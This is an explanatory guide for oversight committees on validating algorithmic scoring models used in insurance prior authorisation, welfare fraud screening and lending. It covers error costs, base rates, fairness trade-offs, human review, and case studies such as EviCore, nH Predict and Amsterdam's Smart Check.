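A committee learns little from a single accuracy figure. Members need to know what the model predicts, which past cases its developers used, how often it is wrong on the organisation's own cases, who chose the threshold, and whether some groups suffer more of the errors. They should ask in roughly that order, because measuring a model's accuracy is pointless if it predicts the wrong thing.

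### The right target

The target is the outcome that a model learns to predict. The decision turns on whether this person meets the criteria, but developers often choose something else because the organisation already has the data:

| Target | Why developers choose it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Facilities record exact dates | An average doesn't show what one patient needs |
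| Cost of care | Every payment is on file | People who couldn't get care in the past look healthier than they are |
| Past denials | Every old case has a decision | The model copies old mistakes |
| Loan default | The lender knows which borrowers repaid | It knows nothing about the applicants it refused |

The nH Predict algorithm from naviHealth predicts length of stay. Suppose ten similar stroke patients enter a nursing facility, and five need 10 days of care while the other five need 24. A model that predicts 17 days for each of them is exactly right on average, and a hospital could use it to plan beds. But an insurer that used it to end coverage on day 17 would cut off half of the patients a week early.

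A model can also match the organisation's criteria perfectly and still be wrong if the criteria are out of date. EviCore, which the insurer Cigna owns, reviews prior authorization requests for insurers that cover about 100 million people. ProPublica reports that a 2018 federal audit found EviCore had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients because it hadn't kept its cancer guidelines current. Software trained to follow those guidelines would have made the same denials faster.

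This first test needs no data. Someone who knows the criteria writes down the question to be decided under the law or policy, writes the model's target next to it, and describes the people for whom the two would give different answers. If there are many such people, the committee can stop testing.

### The data and the old decisions

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model for choosing which welfare applications the city should investigate. Its developers trained it on past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in that data. The model learned to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted its staff had applied subjectively. The training cases were also unrepresentative, because more than half carried the label, while caseworkers normally flagged only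 about 7% of people.

Validators can measure how reliable past decisions are by having two qualified people each decide the same few hundred past cases independently, without seeing the original decisions. If the two agree on only 85% of cases, a supplier's claim that its model matches past decisions 95% of the time is less impressive than it sounds, because the model may have learned the habits of one office.

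Disagreement of this kind is common in medicine. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheter examination for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio welder whose heart was having trouble pumping blood. His doctor ordered a cheaper stress test instead, and Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. ProPublica asked four cardiology experts to review the case. Three thought the catheter examination was appropriate, and one would have chosen the stress test. A validation team that consulted only the expert who preferred the stress test would have recorded the denial as correct.

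Validators should also run made-up cases with known answers through the whole system, such as an applicant who doesn't reply, a letter that comes back undelivered, or a month with five paydays. MiDAS and the housing office's spreadsheet would both have failed these tests within an afternoon.

### Independent validation on the organisation's own cases

The people who test the model should not have built or sold it, and their budget should not depend on it. They need a random sample of all the organisation's recent cases, not only those that somebody thought suspicious. The cases should also be later than the training data, because a model can do well on cases it was trained on by memorising them.

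According to an OCC bulletin, US bank guidance divides model testing into checking whether the model's design makes sense and whether its predictions match what happened. The guidance also covers validating products bought from suppliers. But it sets no enforceable standard, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models in the same bulletin. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks don't have to validate their models every year. A bank's committee therefore has to decide for itself how much testing is enough.

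The board or committee should at least insist that an outsider can repeat the tests. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't recreate its original split between training and test cases. Some figures for a later version of the model also differed from those in the city's bias report. Lighthouse Reports considered the results substantively the same, but without the original split, nobody can confirm that the test cases weren't also used in training.

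### A base-rate example

The base rate is the share of all cases that fail the criteria. When it is low, even a good model produces many wrong flags.

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests, of which 5% fail the coverage criteria. The model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Of the 5,000 requests that fail the criteria, it flags 4,500.
- Of the 95,000 that meet the criteria, it flags 4,750.

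The model flags 9,250 requests, and 4,750 of them (51%) meet the coverage criteria. If the insurer denied every flagged request, more than half of its denials would be wrongful.

The supplier could still truthfully call the model almost 95% accurate, because it sorts 94,750 of the 100,000 requests correctly. An insurer that approved every request without using a model would be right 95% of the time.

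The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many requests fail the criteria. It would be 18% if 20% of requests failed, but 85% if only 1% did. A supplier's figures from a client with many doubtful requests are therefore a poor guide to how the same software will perform elsewhere.

Clinicians could check the 51% by rereading a random sample of 400 flagged requests, which would estimate it to within about five percentage points. Missed cases are harder to count because only 500 of the 90,750 unflagged requests fail the criteria, so a sample of 400 would contain about two.

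### Putting a price on each error

Whether to deny a case depends on the probability q that it fails the criteria, the harm C_wd from a wrongful denial, and the harm C_wa from a wrongful approval.

A denial is wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q)C_wd. An approval is wrong with probability q, so its expected cost is qC_wa. Denial is the cheaper choice only if

(1 − q)C_wd < qC_wa

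which rearranges to

q > C_wd / (C_wd + C_wa)

The threshold is 0.9 if a wrongful denial is nine times as bad as a wrongful approval, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad.

The flagged requests in the base-rate example fail the criteria 49% of the time, so neither threshold justifies denying them as a group. If a wrongful approval counts as a loss of 1 unit and a wrongful denial as a loss of 9, denying every flagged request would produce a total loss of 43,250 units, including the failing requests that the model missed, compared with 5,000 for approving everything.

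The formula works only if the score is an accurate probability. Validators can check this by grouping cases with similar scores. Roughly 90% of the cases that score about 0.9 should turn out to fail the criteria. If only 60% do, a threshold of 0.9 is much harsher than it appears.

Whoever sets a threshold also decides how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if they don't realize it. Automatic denial at 0.6 treats a wrongful denial as only one and a half times as bad as a wrongful approval. An insurer that counted only its own money might assign no cost to a wrongful denial, which would put the threshold at zero and lead it to deny any request with the slightest doubt. That would ignore the harm to the patient, which neither a data scientist nor a contractor has the authority to do. The committee should therefore set the ratio between the two harms, record its reasons, and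 ask the board to approve the ratio as one of the limits on the system.

Members may find it easier to discuss how many wrongful approvals they would accept to prevent one wrongful denial. They don't have to agree on an exact number. An answer of 5 gives a threshold of 0.83 and an answer of 15 gives 0.94, and the validators can show how many people fall between the two. The ratio should vary by service, since a week's wait for a routine scan does less harm than losing a place in a nursing facility.

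### EviCore's adjustable threshold

EviCore's software scores each request for its chance of approval. Former employees told ProPublica and its reporting partner, the Capitol Forum, that the software approves requests with high scores automatically and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. The software can't deny a request, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. But the company could choose the threshold for review, such as a score of 75% or 95%, a setting some insiders called "the dial".

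Suppose 10,000 requests score between 75% and 95%, with an average of 85%. At the lower setting, the software approves them all. At the higher setting, reviewers look at every one and deny about 1,500 if the scores are accurate. Some or all of those denials may be correct, but the scores can't show which, because they predict what reviewers will decide, not whether patients meet the criteria.

Several former employees said that EviCore adjusted the threshold without telling its clients when savings looked too small to justify a contract. When doctors or employers complained about denials, insurers could ask the company to deny fewer requests. Under some contracts, EviCore took on the cost of claims. If an insurer usually spent $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore held the bill below that, EviCore kept the difference or shared it with the insurer.

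In a statement for EviCore, Cigna said the company used algorithms in some clinical programmes "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors. It added that doctors can appeal, that the teams who develop algorithms and handle contracts work separately from the reviewers, and that EviCore monitors the results of its decisions. EviCore also said it bases decisions solely on its guidelines and interprets them the same way for every client.

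Both accounts could be true. Software that only approves requests still affects how many people are denied, because it determines how many requests reach a reviewer. The former employees were anonymous, however, and EviCore's denial rate doesn't prove their case. The company denied almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022, but it specialises in expensive procedures that insurers have more reason to question. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the amount of manual review didn't appear to break any standard, but he doubted that a company paid to reduce claims would review them objectively, as the law requires.

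A committee can work out a defensible setting. Suppose a review costs r, a wrongful approval costs C_wa, and reviewers are always right. If q is the chance that a request should be denied, automatic approval is cheaper when qC_wa < r, or q < r/C_wa. A setting of 95% leaves a 5% chance that the request should be denied, which makes sense if a wrongful approval costs 20 times as much as a review. A setting of 75% makes sense if it costs four times as much. Real reviewers also wrongly deny some requests, so the committee should count those denials as a cost of reviewing more cases. It should not take a client's disappointing savings into account.

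### Comparing groups

The usual first test compares approval rates between groups. If a lender approves 60% of men and 48% of women, the ratio is 0.8. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and credit analysts often use the same threshold, though it doesn't settle whether a lender has discriminated. Validators should also compare how often each kind of error occurs in each group, and how often a flag is wrong.

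These tests can give conflicting answers. Suppose a benefits model catches 80% of the applications that fail the criteria and wrongly flags 10% of the others, in both of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications that fail the criteria | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 90 |
| Applications passed without a flag | 760 | 830 |
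| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 53% |

A person who meets the criteria has the same 10% chance of a wrong flag in either group. But the model passes fewer people in group A, and a flag is much less reliable in group B. The difference in base rates causes the conflict. If b is a group's base rate, c the share of failing cases that the model catches and f the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are wrong is

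(1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bc]

If two groups have the same c and f but different b, this share must differ between them unless the model makes no wrong flags.

The committee must therefore choose which comparison matters most, and should do so before seeing the results. For denials, the most direct measure is the chance that someone who meets the criteria is refused. The other comparisons are still useful, as a gap in approval rates may reflect real differences in who qualifies or a data fault that affects one group more. A difference in measured base rates can come from biased past decisions.

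### Equally accurate credit models with smaller gaps

A lender can often build several models that predict default about equally well but refuse different people. Legal scholars and computer scientists call this model multiplicity. It matters in disparate impact law, which covers neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group more than others. As *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, a firm can justify such a rule, for instance by showing that its credit score predicts default reasonably well. The plaintiff can then offer an alternative that serves the firm's goals equally well and has less disparate impact.

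*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that less discriminatory alternatives exist "in nearly all cases", and that companies should be required to make reasonable efforts to find them. Companies are better placed to search than the people they refuse, who can't see the data or build rival models. But the existence of an alternative doesn't establish how much it would narrow the gap between groups for a particular lender.

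A lender could train 200 models with different variables and settings and compare them. Suppose its preferred model has a default rate of 4.0% among approved borrowers and approves 60% of one group and 42% of another, a ratio of 0.70. Another model has a default rate of 4.1% and approves 59% and 48%, a ratio of 0.81. With 10,000 approved loans, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.1 percentage points in default rates. The lender would need a good reason to prefer the first model.

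The committee should decide beforehand how much accuracy it would give up for a fairer model. It should also have the chosen model tested on fresh cases, because the best of 200 models probably scored well partly by chance on the data used to select it. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally can't ask applicants their race, so testers estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds further error.

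### US lending law on disparate impact

Federal regulators stopped treating disparate impact as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 2026. The Act's Regulation B had referred to an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB removed that reference in a final rule issued in April, which took effect on July 21. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* quotes the new text, under which the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

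Intentional discrimination remains illegal. That includes using a neutral factor as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic, if the lender designed or applied the factor to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The Federal Trade Commission has also said it will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims, as National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Theories* reports.

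Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in Washington in May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell analysis or software that helps lenders find bias, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary* gives January 12, 2027, as the deadline for the last brief. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit on October 29. Lenders are subject to the new rule unless a court sets it aside.

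The legal dispute is mostly about wording. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, relying partly on a phrase about practices that "otherwise make unavailable" housing. The regulators point out that the credit statute has no such phrase. The plaintiffs in Washington reply that it bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and argue that the Court had already read similar language in employment law to cover discriminatory effects. The regulators have a serious textual argument, but they have to explain why nearly fifty years of regulation was mistaken.

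Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026, the US housing department proposed removing its disparate-impact regulation (Federal Register, 2026), and lenders should check whether the repeal is final. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains that the Act's protections would survive the repeal but would be harder to enforce.

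The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business loans. State law can still apply to these products, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) singles out New Jersey. Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. A lender that works in several states would be unwise to stop testing. Group tests also help it find reliable borrowers that a faulty model turns away.

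### Smart Check, from design to cancellation

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers chose which welfare applications to investigate, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that uncovered real problems. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

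The developers built the model using outcomes from 3,400 past investigations, and chose a type of model that lets people see how each factor affects the score. The model used 15 factors, including assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Staff still made the final decision.

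The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member group that included people on benefits, objected, and the city dropped age and several other variables in response. In March 2022 the council still called for the experiment to end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

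The city then tested the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who didn't warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
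| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But two groups can score equally on that measure while applicants with nothing to investigate are more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. Judging from the figures, about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others warranted investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, an applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 28% chance of being flagged if she was Dutch and 37% if she wasn't.

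The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had warranted investigation and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents, who were already wrongly flagged more often, and other applicants widened. When base rates differ between groups and a model makes mistakes, it is mathematically impossible to make every measure equal. But a better model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

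The city had also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than they were in internal tests. The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023 based on those results.

The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had but was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

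The threshold probably explains many of the extra flags. Suppose half of the training cases warranted investigation and the scores were accurate for that mix. A score of 0.56 then meant odds of about 1.27 to 1 that a case warranted investigation. If only 7% of real applications do, those odds have to be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives a probability of roughly 9%. Only a score of about 0.94 would have meant a 56% probability in the real caseload. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true share is unknown, but the threshold was clearly far too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it.

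The reversed bias is harder to explain, but may be partly due to chance. Suppose, for example, that the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17% of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the model treated men and women alike. The team wanted roughly another 12 months of testing, which was reasonable for a research project, but the people in the tests were applying for money to live on.

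Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, which prevented a direct comparison. A pilot needs this comparison so the committee can tell whether the model is better than the process it replaces.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

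The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and more equal in its treatment of almost all groups. Those claims came from tests before the pilot. A committee elsewhere that relied on the entry could easily repeat the mistake.

In an interview in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, researcher Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and that organisations should address its causes instead of adjusting the model afterwards. Amsterdam's experience supports her first point, and also supports running small pilots with criteria fixed in advance. The city had decided to judge the model on bias and on whether it outperformed caseworkers, and it stopped when the model failed on both.

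### Evidence that justifies refusal

Any of the following is enough for a committee to refuse a system or send it back:

- **Wrong target.** The model predicts cost, past denials or an average, and nobody can show how often that differs from the criteria.
- **Unreliable past decisions.** Nobody has rechecked the decisions used for training, or qualified people often disagree about them.
- **Failure on simple cases.** A blank reply, a missing record or an irregular payday produces a wrong result.
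- **No independent validation.** Only the builder or supplier has tested the model, or outsiders can't repeat the tests.
- **No local evidence.** The results come from another organisation, or from cases unlike those that normally arrive.
- **Too many wrongful denials.** At the proposed threshold, the expected number exceeds the board's limit.
- **Misleading scores.** Cases with a score of 0.9 fail the criteria much less than 90% of the time.
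- **No owner for the costs.** Nobody can state the ratio behind the threshold, or someone who gains from denials can change it alone.
- **No improvement.** The model does no better than the present process, or than approving everyone.
- **An unexplained gap between groups.** People who meet the criteria are more likely to be refused in one group, and the owner can't explain or reduce the difference.
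- **A better alternative.** An equally accurate model has smaller gaps, and the owner has no good reason for rejecting it.
- **A failed pilot.** The model missed the standards set before the pilot began, and the owner proposes to lower them.

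## Human review, reasons and appeals

Organisations usually answer worries about a model by saying that a person makes the final decision. All three insurers in the Senate inquiry said so, as did EviCore and the city of Amsterdam. A committee can easily check that a person signs every denial, but will find it much harder to check whether that person notices and reverses the model's mistakes.

In the base-rate example, the model wrongly flagged 4,750 requests that met the coverage criteria. If reviewers catch 90% of those mistakes, 475 patients are wrongly denied coverage, compared with 4,275 if they catch 10%. The insurer could describe its process in the same words in both cases.

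In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight those policies expect of them. Worse, he thought, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm, and then submit that evidence to public review.

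### How review becomes nominal

The simplest cause is lack of time. A clinician can read a therapist's notes from a nursing facility in ten minutes, but little more than the recommendation in ten seconds. At ten minutes each, the 9,250 flagged requests in the example would take about 1,540 hours to review, most of a year's work for one person. At 1.2 seconds each, the pace alleged at Cigna, they would take about three hours. An organisation that bought the model to save staff time has a reason to budget closer to three hours.

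A reviewer who sees "deny" before she opens the file may read it for reasons to agree. Software that only approves requests can have a similar effect, because she knows the software did not approve any of the cases in her queue. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations warned that staff might feel pressure to rubber-stamp recommendations even from approval-only tools, and recommended that CMS extend its rules for utilization management committees to prevent such rubber-stamping.

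Managers can also discourage staff from disagreeing with the model. They may score staff on how often they agree with it, or let them accept a recommendation with one click but require a written justification and a supervisor's signature to reject it. For someone reviewing a hundred cases a day, even two extra minutes per disagreement is a strong reason to agree. Where wrongful denials do more harm than wrongful approvals, denying should take more work than approving.

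### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a process Cigna uses to check claims. The software checks whether Cigna's coverage policy lists the patient's diagnosis code as a reason for the test or treatment, a comparison that doesn't require AI. If the diagnosis isn't listed, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign the denial.

ProPublica reported in March 2023, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients then sued, alleging that doctors signed denials in batches without evaluating each claim.

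In Kisting-Leung and Cigna's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative. Cigna said PxDx was designed to speed up approvals, and that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a denial. It also quoted ProPublica's report that the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

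The two sides agree that software selects the claims and a doctor signs the denials. They disagree about how long the doctor takes and whether her work counts as a medical review. Even if the 1.2-second figure is right, the denials weren't necessarily wrong, since a rule that matches codes correctly may need little checking. But the doctor's signature would have added almost nothing. Cigna also describes the review as limited to the information submitted with the claim, in which a clerk's coding mistake can look the same as an unnecessary test. Cigna says its doctors can reverse a denial if an appeal supplies the missing information, but the patient then has to do the work that the first review left out.

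The judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits in March 2025. He allowed some of them to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and had violated California's unfair competition law. Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when Kisting-Leung and Cigna's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed deadlines of October 29 for the motion to proceed as a class action and January 11, 2027, for Cigna's reply. Both dates were two to three weeks later than those the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) had set in April. At that point, the trial was scheduled for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and neither side's account of the reviews has yet been tested at trial.

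### nH Predict and the Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which alleges that the nH Predict algorithm replaced doctors in deciding when to end coverage. The "90% error rate" often quoted from the complaint is actually the share of challenged denials that were reversed.

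In the most serious allegation about human review, HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the average of a large caseload, stays longer and shorter than projected could offset each other, but a coordinator would still have to find a shorter stay to make up for each longer one. No court has yet made findings about how naviHealth used the target.

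UnitedHealth Group gives its version in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set the date of the next coverage review, but they make the final choice of date. The company also states that coordinators haven't used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests that they did before then.

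The review dates matter because a patient can lose coverage only when somebody reviews her case. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending a stay. A patient with two reviews has about a 10% chance of a wrongful denial, and a patient with four has about 19%. If a low projection leads coordinators to schedule earlier and more frequent reviews, the tool could increase wrongful denials even if no doctor sees its output. Nobody has shown that this happened at naviHealth, but a committee wouldn't detect such an effect if it asked only whether doctors saw the projection.

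The surviving claims are about contracts. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company broke that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) postponed the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It ordered the company to produce documents about the tool's purpose and design, but not the tool's source code, and about how the company evaluates, pays and disciplines coordinators. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict and name the board's members, although it had argued that these were irrelevant. Members of other oversight committees should assume that a court may order their documents to be produced too.

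In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask to proceed as a class, and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told both sides to propose extensions (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court also allowed UnitedHealth Group to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine (*Defendants’ Motion to Amend*, 2026), which limits lawsuits that would in effect change rates filed with a regulator. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to September 18, includes no ruling on the class or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

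### Whether people correct faulty recommendations

Experienced professionals often follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

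Training people to use AI doesn't necessarily stop its errors from misleading them. In a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI. All the doctors worked through six cases with help from a chatbot, but for half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the chatbot's six answers. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment.

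*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had the extra work of correcting each error they reported were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, which is a reason not to fill a review team with people who are enthusiastic about the model.

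The study closest to lending is Gaudeul and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't filter out the discrimination.

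*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. But when people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. In one bird identification task, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In a task about spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%, so human review made the AI's answers worse.

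Staff at a real public agency have also caught a model's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault assigned the wrong risk score to some reports of child neglect or abuse. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that call screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The screeners could compare the score with what the caller said and with the family's records, while a doctor who sees only a diagnosis code has much less to check a model's output against.

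A model can also help by directing people's attention. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025), AI sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists and most of the others to one. The radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than the usual pairs working without it, with 44% less reading work and a similar rate of false alarms. The trial didn't test AI without radiologists.

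None of these experiments involved reviewers deciding real coverage or credit cases under production targets, so an insurer or lender can't assume its own reviewers would catch errors at the same rate. But the results do make it unreasonable to assume that the rate is high. A committee should test the model alone, the reviewers alone and the two together on the same cases, because reviewers can make a good model's decisions worse.

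### When the score is the decision

European courts have dealt with nominal human review in credit decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its general method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

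The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the lender, which hadn't calculated the score, couldn't explain it.

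Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, organisations may automate such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, that person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The Court didn't say how often a lender must depart from a score to avoid "drawing strongly" on it. A lender whose underwriters depart from the score in 1% of cases would have trouble arguing that the underwriters make the decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22, so lenders should check the wording in force.

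In February 2025, the Court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of a credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company that assessed her had actually used her data. A formula would not be enough, but the company could show how different data would have changed the result. Trade secrets do not automatically justify a refusal, because a court or regulator can examine them and decide what she should receive.

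### Laws that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another health professional competent in the field must decide after considering the patient's history and their doctor's recommendation. The software can't rely only on data about groups of patients, and the insurer must periodically review its performance. California already required a clinician to make these denials, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that older rule.

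Other states have chosen different wording:

| State | In force since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system can't make a denial "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland | October 2025 | AI can't deny, delay or change care, and must use the patient's own information |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI can't be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each such denial and use independent judgment |

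Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy with a nominal review, because a doctor who signs after two seconds could say that AI wasn't the only basis. Arizona's law addresses nominal review most directly, because it bars the medical director from relying solely on someone else's recommendation. But none of these laws sets a minimum time per case or requires insurers to test whether their doctors catch mistakes. They also generally don't cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law overrides state insurance rules for those plans.

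Federal law also overrides most of these rules for Medicare Advantage, but CMS has issued its own interpretation. Its *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) explains that an insurer can use software to predict a patient's length of stay but can't end coverage on that prediction alone. Before the insurer sends a termination notice, someone must reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. An insurer's committee can check this by comparing the dates of the last assessment and the notice in a sample of files.

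### Testing the reviewers

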